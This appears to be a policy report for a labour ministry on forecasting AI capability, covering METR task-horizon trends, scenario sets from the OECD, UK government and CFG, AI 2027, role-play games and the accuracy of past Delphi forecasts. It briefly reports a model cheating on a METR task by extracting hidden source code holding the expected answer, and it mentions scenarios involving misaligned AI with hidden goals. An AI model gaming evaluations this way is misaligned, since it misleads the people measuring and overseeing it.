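The ministry's milestone is a 50% success rate on one-month software projects. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, which the ministry's brief rounded to 160. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. That would take about 10 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 13.5 months if it is four months, and 24 months if it is seven.

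METR measured the 16-hour lower bound in spring 2026, so at these rates the agent would arrive in early 2027, around the middle of 2027 or in spring 2028. At the fastest rate, the ministry would know the answer before its June 2027 deadline for choosing the number of places, but at the slowest it would not know until after it had accepted applications.

The November update changes this forecast. If GPT-6 Astra had a task horizon of 40 hours when it came out in September 2026, only 2.1 doublings remain. They would take about six months at the fastest of the three rates, eight at the middle one and 14 at the slowest, so the agent would arrive by November 2027 even at the slowest rate. This is only a rough check, because it combines a starting point from the new suite with doubling times from the old ones.

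Requiring greater reliability would delay the milestone. The 80 per cent task horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, so reaching 167 hours would take 5.4 doublings. If each doubling took four months, an agent that succeeds at 167-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time would arrive in early 2028.

### The case for and against extrapolation

METR's trend has lasted since 2019, through several changes in how developers train models. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. The AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

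Trends in known inputs also support extrapolation. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and the amount of training data has grown 2.6-fold a year. Models have improved predictably as these inputs grew, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists computing power, investment and scaling laws among the inputs with predictive value. Companies have to plan large data centres well in advance, so forecasters can anticipate some of the next few years' growth.

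But the inputs cannot grow at this rate forever. If computing use quadruples every year, it grows 256-fold in four years. Even if computing became a third cheaper each year, the total cost would rise about fiftyfold over that period. Scaling laws are also only patterns in past data, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the theories behind them do not guarantee useful improvements from further scaling.

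One source of recent progress, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, may run out sooner. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its training reinforces what worked. If a company uses 1 per cent of its training compute for this and increases the amount 40-fold a year while its total compute grows fourfold, the share reaches 10 per cent after one year and 100 per cent after two. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January update, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year to nearer the earlier threefold. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

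METR says it has not fitted a curve that levels off because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. It also notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means the trend so far cannot show whether one is close.

Progress could also accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative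 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration.

Changes in method have only a modest effect on forecasts. The January suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's task horizon by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes. At a doubling time of four months, that brings a forecast forward by about two and a half months. The 20 per cent correction in March moves it back by less than six weeks.

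Cheating is harder to deal with. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes measures the wrong ability, but counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

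### Test tasks and real work

The strongest objection is that METR's tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so agents could remain worse at work that requires judgement.

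METR has found similar exponential growth in task horizons, from different starting points, in other areas with checkable tasks, such as operating a computer. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for problems such as ambiguous instructions. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

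Part of this gap comes from the people in the comparison. An expert who knows a company's code might finish in an hour what takes METR's contractors up to ten hours. A constant gap only delays the forecast date. For example, a tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at a doubling time of four months. Extrapolation fails only if the gap keeps growing, which Naam says it does.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures that help to test this. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two figures for each month gives these rough task horizons:

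| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a crude estimate, especially for the 80 per cent figures, which are well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that Naam is right about reliable work and that the case for extrapolation is stronger at 50 per cent, where the task horizon doubled in about five months. Agents became much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. This could happen if agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a faulty tool.

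For the ministry, this difference matters more than the choice between METR's doubling times. If OpenAI's 50 per cent figure kept doubling every five months, an agent would complete half of the one-month projects in 2029, two years before the first students graduate. At the growth rate since March, an agent that completes 80 per cent of them would not arrive within the ministry's planning horizon. An employer could use the 50 per cent agent if checking its work were cheap, but would still need programmers to check it and to take over when the agent failed.

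### How the OECD used extrapolation

Hobbs and colleagues developed their four scenarios with foresight methods and expert advice, then supplemented them with past trends to make them "cohesive and concrete". Extrapolating from these trends helped them to say what "slower" or "faster" progress would mean in practice. They plotted each scenario as the length of software task that leading AI systems could complete with 80 per cent success.

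In the scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 can do well-scoped tasks that take a person hours or days. In the scenario where progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. Describing the scenarios by task length makes them easier to compare and lets officials see later which scenario events most resemble.

The OECD's month-long tasks are also not a simple extension of METR's trend. Starting from four hours in spring 2026, an 80 per cent task horizon that doubled only every seven months would reach a month in 2029. The OECD's scenario of continued progress allows until 2030 for this, but it covers many kinds of professional computer work, where AI may be well behind its performance on METR's software tasks.

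## Scenarios and role-play exercises

The labour ministry can extrapolate a trend to estimate when an agent will be able to complete one-month projects, but it also needs to know what employers, companies and governments might do once the agent exists. Employers might adopt it within a year or refuse to trust it, and the number of companies selling it might be two or fifty. A handful of such factors produces more combinations than a team can think through, so the team needs a way to choose among them without picking only the futures it already had in mind.

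### From combinations to scenarios

The ministry's team needed only two factors, arrival and adoption, for its four scenarios. With two states per factor, three factors would give eight combinations and nine would give 512. Morphological analysis keeps such large sets manageable because the team checks pairs of states from different factors instead of whole futures. Nine factors have 144 such pairs, and each pair that cannot occur together rules out the 128 combinations that contain it.

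The Government Office for Science combined this method with workshops for its 2023 scenarios. It drew on over 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties (factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain): AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations (2⁵). It then tested every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

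The vote therefore removed eight futures that had passed the consistency tests. A policy that works in all five published scenarios could still fail in one of those eight. The Government Office for Science also hurried the work so that the scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives as a result.

CFG published more of its reasoning, so outsiders can see why it dropped many of the factors it considered. It began with 25 that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. It then dropped those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. For example, it dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because a blockade would matter mostly through its effects on chip supply and on rivalry with the United States, and it dropped job losses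 because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Leaving out job losses is reasonable for a general set of scenarios, but the labour ministry would have to put them back in.

Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

- Can AI agents reliably do routine cognitive tasks on their own?
- Can they speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Has someone solved alignment, so that AI systems share their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
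- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download a very powerful model?
- Are the American and Chinese governments racing for a decisive advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI?

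Three of the rules CFG used to remove combinations exclude those whose answers don't fit together. Applying these three rules one after another cuts the number of combinations from 512 to 280.

| Rule | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No unsolved alignment without automated AI research | 128 | 384 |
| No escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research | 64 | 320 |
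| No clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement | 40 | 280 |

On its own, the second rule would remove 128 combinations, but the first rule has already removed half of them. The third rule involves three factors that the other rules do not mention, so it removes one-eighth of what is left.

These rules depend heavily on judgement. Unsolved alignment without automated research is logically possible, since it describes the world in which CFG was writing. CFG excluded it because misalignment is less of a concern when AI systems are less capable, in effect merging futures that differed only on a question it thought would not matter much. The second rule rests on a guess that governments would not treat AI as a high enough priority to start racing until AI was speeding up its own development. They might, however, start earlier because they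 expect this to happen.

The third rule comes closest to being logically necessary. If an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China cannot be less than a year. But "less than a year ahead" also covers being behind, so a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both conditions, and the rule removes that future too. In explaining the rule, CFG also reverses its own definition and describes the narrow lead as at least a year. Under that definition, the two conditions would not conflict.

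CFG justified its fourth rule by relevance alone. It thought that powerful downloadable models might exist without large-scale misuse, but excluded this possibility because policymakers had more need to prepare for misuse. The printed formula pairs downloadable models with failed guardrails, which is the opposite of what the explanation describes. Either version removes a quarter of the remaining combinations, leaving 210.

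CFG then used its judgement to group the surviving combinations into about ten archetypes, asking whether a change in one factor would alter the story enough to affect a decision. Experts then commented on drafts, and their feedback led to changes. For example, CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but the experts persuaded it that a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so it wrote an ending for each. The published set has five main scenarios (The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), with alternative endings.

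The consistency rules removed fewer than half the combinations, so morphological analysis did not really produce the five scenarios. Its main benefit is a record of what the team excluded and why. A reader who thinks a Chinese front-runner is plausible can see where the team excluded that future and put it back, which would be much harder if the team had just written five stories.

### Whether a plateau is still plausible

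Hobbs and colleagues built the OECD's four scenarios around one question, how fast AI capabilities will improve by 2030. They extrapolated from a model that could succeed at 137-minute software tasks 50% of the time, and varied the assumed time for that task length to double.

| OECD scenario | Assumed doubling time | Software task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
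| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress Continues | Seven months throughout | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

The OECD's days seem to be 24 hours long, so an official who read them as eight-hour working days would underestimate these lengths by a factor of three. Its plateau for scientific questions, for example, is twice 741 minutes, which the OECD gives as one day. Two such days equal six working days, and 24 equal about three and a half working months.

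The date of the fastest scenario, Progress Accelerates, also depends on an assumed rate of acceleration that the OECD admits is relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30 per cent faster than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3 per cent it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration it could still arrive by 2037. The date therefore reflects the assumed rate and is not independent evidence of when such systems will exist.

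Each OECD scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance further than others. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but systems remain poor at learning and remembering. In "Digital-Only AI", they remain poor at physical tasks. Some members of the OECD's expert group wanted scenarios to differ in more than overall capability. The variants partly achieve this, but they include little about who controls AI or how people use it.

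The UK's June 2026 update covers those questions. Its five scenarios use three levels of AI capability, so some share a level and differ in other ways. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

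The middle pair of scenarios is probably the most useful for the labour ministry. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, so the ministry could not work out which to expect even from a perfect forecast of capability. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks, partly for social and legal reasons, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, recruitment of beginners collapses in many sectors, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Demand for experienced experts holds up, so there would eventually be a shortage of them if nobody trained beginners.

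The two sets agree in the middle of their ranges, where AI in 2030 can complete projects that take a person about a month. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sets share advisers. Hobbs was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the UK's update. He and his OECD co-author Dexter Docherty also contributed to CFG's scenarios, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario.

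They disagree about how slow progress could be. In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, which Hobbs and colleagues consider plausible. They cite signs that larger models bring smaller gains than developers expected, and the possibility that training models to reason will help little outside mathematics and coding. They also give reasons to doubt a stall. Some useful new algorithms will probably appear by 2030, and even disappointing returns from larger models would bring some improvement.

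The Government Office for Science has no scenario in which AI capabilities stay near their 2026 level, since even its lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026. In its Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code and progress slows only after 2028. The Office argues that even after a marked slowdown, companies would find new ways to build AI into products.

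Part of the difference is due to timing, since the OECD used evidence up to October 2025 and the British team was still consulting sources in May 2026. In software, models have already passed the OECD's plateau. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was 16 hours, four times the length that Progress Stalls gives for 2030. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but this does not explain the gap, because doubling GPT-5's result on the newer tasks gives only about seven hours. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks about a working week long, close to the 48 hours that Progress Slows gives for mid-2030.

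AI progress could still plateau at the level of late 2026, and the OECD notes that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. The British set of scenarios handles this possibility less well. That matters little to a department testing whether it could cope with powerful AI, but a department whose budget relies on savings from better AI needs to know what happens if AI does not improve.

The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the British scenarios, treating high capability as a given and keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its team examined how each would affect patients, staff and fairness, then asked clinicians, regulators and others whether the results were credible. The interviews could improve these three scenarios, but a plan that worked in all of them would still be untested against AI that proved less capable than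 expected.

### What the British government changed

The 2026 update kept the five uncertainties from 2023 with small adjustments and added a sixth, labour displacement. Labour displacement had been part of the uncertainty about how widely people use AI, so a single score covered both AI's spread and its effect on jobs.

That combination hid an inconsistency in the 2023 scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, where adoption scored only 3 out of 5. The Office raised the score to 5 in the successor, Transformation Economy, because job losses on that scale would require many firms to adopt AI. The original consistency tests were unlikely to catch the conflict because they compared separate factors, and this one was within a single factor. Teams that merge factors to limit the number of combinations risk missing similar conflicts.

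AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because the Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to develop. AI Wild West became Open Frontier, with more coverage of the benefits of models that anyone can download. The Office lowered the scenario's capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. Two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI overlapped, so the Office merged them into Take-Off.

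The merger made room for Augmented Growth, which the Office added to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out largely favourable futures because most of the experts it spoke to thought such futures would require government action, which the scenarios excluded. This was a sensible way to test policies for managing risk, but officials also need to know whether a policy would waste an opportunity, and they cannot learn that from difficult futures alone.

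The Office changed some scores more to fit the scenarios' stories than to reflect events. Take-Off scores 1 for security, while its main predecessor scored 4 for safety. The Office explains that 1 fits the scenario's themes better and accounts for those of the scenario merged into it, so the drop is not a measured fall in AI safety between 2023 and 2026. The scores are also approximate, as Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the main text but 2 in the annex that explains the changes. The scores help readers compare scenarios within a set, but the differences between the two sets mostly reflect editing.

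### AI 2027's single dated story

The AI Futures Project took a different approach in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote one detailed story with dates and alternative endings, which the writer Scott Alexander rewrote in a more engaging style. According to the project's *About Us*, the team drew on more than a dozen role-play exercises with hundreds of people, and the company FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts of timelines and revenue. Hundreds of people reviewed the text.

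The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These payments give outsiders a reason to look for mistakes, although the team decides whether a critic has changed its view.

Someone writing a dated story has to explain how each event leads to the next. To describe 2028 in detail, for example, they have to ask whether companies could have built enough data centres by then and whether governments would have let them. A set of end states for 2030 can include a future that could not come about in time, and the people who wrote it might never notice. Dates also let readers grade the story against real events as they happen.

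A long scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten important steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. AI 2027 is therefore more useful for finding out which steps matter and what people disagree about than as a timetable.

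CFG tried to get some of both advantages by writing its scenarios year by year and giving several of them the same early years. For instance, progress in automating AI research is the same in Arms Race and Diplomacy until 2027, when a state-backed training run produces a leap in Arms Race. A shared beginning lets readers see which event separates two futures, and a government could make that event a trigger for reviewing its plans.

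### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science, the OECD and CFG all decided not to say how likely their scenarios were. The Office put likelihoods outside its scope. It argues that this kind of uncertainty differs from risk because more data or probability calculations cannot resolve it. Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, say the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030. CFG considered including likelihoods but wanted policymakers to examine each future, and the decisions that might lead to it, instead of asking which was more probable.

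Assigning probabilities to scenarios also poses a technical problem, because the probabilities add up to 100 per cent only if the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap. The OECD says its scenarios do not cover every plausible future, and the Office says the real future will combine elements of several of its scenarios.

Climate researchers had a similar argument in 2001, after the UN's climate panel published emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely a dangerous outcome is, and would guess if the experts did not tell them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists cannot measure frequencies in social development as they might in nature. They argued that any probabilities would be subjective, and that people might think them more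 reliable than they were.

Both points apply to AI. Schneider's point is hard to avoid because a minister with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for five futures. If she spends more on one than another, she has implicitly judged how likely and serious each is, probably with less information than the people who wrote the scenarios. But a figure like "20 per cent for Take-Off" would be hard to interpret, because Take-Off includes superhuman AI, hidden goals, an arms race and mass unemployment, and nobody has said how many of these must happen for the scenario to count as having happened.

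In practice, all three organisations give some indication of how likely their scenarios are. The Office expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, so it seems to consider Open Frontier, in which many companies and nations compete, less likely than some other scenarios. It does not say how much less likely. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted thought a wide range of outcomes plausible but expected performance in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues.

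CFG's scenarios show how readers can go wrong without such information. CFG illustrated them with scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. In Take-off, its fastest scenario, the best score at the end of 2025 is 1.21, which was also the median Metaculus forecast for that date. A reader who assumed that the extreme scenario was the least likely would have disagreed with the forecasters, at least about that year. CFG did mention the match, but in an appendix. Its other fast scenarios had similar scores.

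It seems best to assign probabilities to the factors behind the stories rather than to the stories themselves. For example, forecasters can estimate the probability that an agent will complete half of a set of one-month projects by the end of 2028, and their forecasts can later be scored. This outcome also does not overlap with its opposite. The Metaculus workshop described earlier took a similar approach.

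A decision-maker may only need to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold, which answers much of the worry about false precision. Suppose that redesigning the programming course would cost the ministry £3 million and save £20 million if employers adopt AI agents quickly, but save nothing otherwise. The redesign is worth its cost if the chance of quick adoption is above 15 per cent. If the panel's estimates run from 30 to 60 per cent, the ministry can go ahead despite the disagreement. If they run from 5 to 40 per cent, the ministry should find out why the experts disagree before it decides.

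### Letting people play the actors

Someone writing a scenario decides what every government and company does, and can easily make them all behave as the plot requires. In a role-play exercise, different people play these parts and have to respond to one another. They may find that nobody wants to make a move that seemed obvious to the writer.

Gruetzemacher, whose forecasting framework included a role-playing game, has worked with Shahar Avin and others to develop one called Intelligence Rising. Teams play governments and leading AI companies. In each round, they decide what actions to take and which AI technologies to pursue, and they can negotiate with each other. The facilitators work out the consequences, and the next round starts from there. Technologies build on earlier ones, so a team's research choices affect what it can do later.

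*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. It reports that races to develop AI were destabilising, that cybersecurity was critical to AI development, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. International agreements often emerged, but the teams struggled to make them robust.

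The number of games is large, but the report relies on the experience of people who ran them, some of whom had also designed the game. Facilitators choose the crises and judge whether an agreement holds, so a pattern that recurs across games may come partly from their own beliefs. The fragility of agreements is a good hypothesis to test against the history of arms control, but the games alone cannot show that a real treaty on AI would fail.

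The AI Futures Project runs a shorter, four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. Players start in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario and decide what happens next. At that point, an American company has just built an AI system that is better at coding than any person. China has stolen a copy and is running it, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise over 30 times. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In some games, governments react too slowly and the leading company gains power at their expense. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

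Such results are not reliable estimates of real-world probabilities. If three games out of 30 ended in a world war, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be wide, from about 2 to 27 per cent, and it would describe only how often this game produces a war. The players are not heads of government, and their mistakes have no real consequences. Some may escalate because a war is more interesting than a stalemate, while others may be more cautious than a real leader under pressure. Every group also starts from the same crisis, so the results don't measure how likely that crisis is.

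The exercise cannot count as independent support for AI 2027 either. The team used early games to help write the story, and players now start from that story. They may find its later events believable because they have already accepted its opening assumptions.

A single game can reveal an option that the scenario's writers overlooked, but even thousands of games would not show how often a real government would choose it. Games can also reveal a misunderstanding between two sides that each thought they had been clear. A congressional staff member who plays an AI company may discover how little the company would want to tell the government. A game does not have to be realistic in every respect to produce these findings.

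Role-play exercises can't show when AI will gain an ability. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the designers include the superhuman coder from the start. The team says April 2027 is the last point in its story that seems anything like a robust prediction, and that governments might consider extreme moves after that. In Intelligence Rising, the designers decide which technologies lead to which others. Players can spend more on research, but the effect of that spending depends on the rules. If a game reaches superintelligence in 2028, the date reflects how fast the designers thought AI could progress, as well as some luck. A forecaster who counted it as evidence for 2028 would be counting the designers' opinion twice.

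The date can still affect what the players do. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2030 instead of 2027, the United States would have a different president, China might have more of its own chips, and the public would have three more years of experience with AI agents. Organisers can test how much this matters by running the same game with different starting dates. They could also vary other assumptions one at a time, such as whether China has stolen the model. If groups behave differently when China has not stolen it, a government has some reason to think that better security at AI companies would affect the rivalry as well as protect secrets.

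The labour ministry could use a much smaller game. Twelve people might spend an afternoon playing employers, colleges, applicants and the ministry. The facilitator would announce that an independent tester had confirmed the one-month milestone in December 2027, a month before applications open. The ministry plans to review the size of the intake within a month, but applicants might withdraw in the first week, or employers might stop sponsoring students before the review ends. The team could then replay the game with the announcement in 2029, when the first students would already be on the course. If colleges cut teaching posts in both versions, the ministry should prepare for that regardless of which date forecasters think is more likely.

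## How accurate past exercises have been

The ministry's team now has expert forecasts, a measured trend and a set of scenarios, and must decide how much to trust each. Past exercises offer some guidance, because many of the dates they covered have now passed.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to score a predicted date is by its error in years. An expert who predicted 2020 for something that happened in 2026 was six years early. Recording the direction of each error is also useful, because a group that is always six years early can adjust its forecasts, which doesn't work when the errors go both ways. If the event still hasn't happened, the score is only a lower limit, so at the end of 2026 an unmet forecast for 2020 was at least six years early.

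The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for a probability forecast, and lower is better. The evaluator counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts this from the stated probability, and squares the result. A forecaster who gives an event a 10 per cent chance scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

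When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying zero to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50 per cent to play safe raises it to 0.25. A low score may only mean that the questions were easy, so evaluators compare forecasters on the same questions and against simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change.

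Evaluators cannot calculate a squared-error score for a scenario that has no probability. One alternative is to check whether the outcome fell within the range the scenarios covered. A team could pass that test by covering almost everything, so evaluators should also check which outcomes the set excluded. The British scenarios for 2030, for example, omit a plateau in AI progress.

The other alternative is to ask whether decisions improved. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) took a similar view, arguing that people should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners use forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios, which would also make usefulness the test. But this is hard to demonstrate, since nobody can observe what the client would have decided without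 the exercise. The labour ministry could at least write down which option it favours before it sees the results, and later record whether it changed its mind and why. That would show any influence on the decision, which is necessary for improving it but not sufficient.

### RAND's forecasts of 1964

The forecasts in the broad American study that preceded Japan's surveys are old enough to check. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked six panels about scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons over the next fifty years. Of the about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 people per panel answered each one.

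In the first questionnaire, the organisers asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to suggest inventions that were both needed and feasible. In the second, panel members gave the probability that each invention would arrive within certain periods. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each member thought the chance reached 50 per cent. Later rounds followed the usual Delphi pattern of feedback and revision.

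The panels' combined forecasts were that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translating machines would be helping people communicate, and drugs to control personality would be in wide use. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars and automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The panels expected a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Their forecast of war was more accurate. The median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 per cent, and none occurred, which gives a Brier score of 0.01, although a single event is very weak evidence of accuracy.

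The forecast about intelligent machines is the most instructive because the record shows how the panel arrived at it. The final question was when a machine would exist that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". "Comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the third questionnaire, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, which added the explanation of "comprehends", the median was 1990 and the middle half had narrowed to 1984–2000.

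General-purpose models that can read arbitrary printed questions with diagrams arrived only in the 2020s, so the final median was more than thirty years early. The third-round range had included the right decade, but a fourth round with a clearer question narrowed the panel's range so that it no longer covered that decade.

Gordon and Helmer measured this narrowing across all the questions they repeated and found that the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. They did not call this accuracy or claim that the predictions were reliable. They admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and thought they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. They also found that the spread of answers was about as wide as the distance to the event, so a forecast for 20 years ahead typically had a middle range of 20 years. By that standard,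 the panel was unusually confident about the IQ machine, which it placed 26 years away with a range of only 16 years.

### Japan's reviews and Sackman's criticism

Japan's series of surveys should be a better test than a single study, which may do badly by chance. Reviewers there have sorted the topics in the early surveys by whether they came true fully, partly or not at all. They judged that roughly two-thirds of the topics in the first survey, from 1971, had come at least partly true about twenty years later, but fewer than half of those had come true in full.

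This realisation rate measures something different from RAND's record, although it sounds better. A topic counts as realised whether it arrived in the forecast year or fifteen years late, so the rate can only rise over time. The rate also depends on what counts as "partly" realised and on how ambitious the topics were. A panel that listed only improvements already under way in laboratories would score close to 100 per cent. And since the surveys were meant to guide Japanese technology, some topics may have come true because the survey encouraged people to work on them. The rate is therefore decent evidence that the experts chose sensible topics, but poor evidence of how accurate their dates were.

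Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, thought Delphi studies were not good enough to be worth scoring. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he compared them with the professional standards for psychological tests and found vague questions, loosely chosen experts and little attempt to check whether the results were reliable. He thought anonymity let people give careless opinions without having to answer for them. He also argued that the feedback between rounds created artificial agreement by pressuring people to conform, and he recommended that organisations stop using the method until someone had shown that it worked.

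Sackman's critique drew two main replies. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but said that this was no reason to condemn the method. Joseph Coates, the futurist who wanted foresight to produce robust policies, argued that Sackman had missed the point, because people value Delphi for considered judgement on problems where no adequate theory exists. That is a reasonable defence of exercises that explore ideas, but for those that produce dates Coates concedes most of Sackman's case, since RAND had promoted Delphi as a way to get the most reliable consensus. The IQ question also looks much like the false agreement that Sackman described.

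Sackman had asked for evidence, and experimenters later supplied some. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999. In 12 comparisons, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of answers from people who had not interacted; they were less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. So the method usually helps, but many of these experiments asked students for facts that the organisers could look up, which is very different from asking scientists to make forecasts about 1990.

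Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong added prediction markets to the comparison in 2011. They had 227 people answer ten factual questions by one of four methods and found no significant difference in accuracy overall. On individual questions, Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two and matched them on eight, while prediction markets did worse than meetings on three. These experiments give the ministry a modest reason to prefer Delphi to an open meeting, but they can't show whether the panel's dates will be right.

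### AI forecasts that have come due

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that most early attempts to forecast AI progress were not very effective, but it describes one exception. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They had an accepted measure and thirty years of data, while most other forecasters of the time were predicting "machine intelligence" without either.

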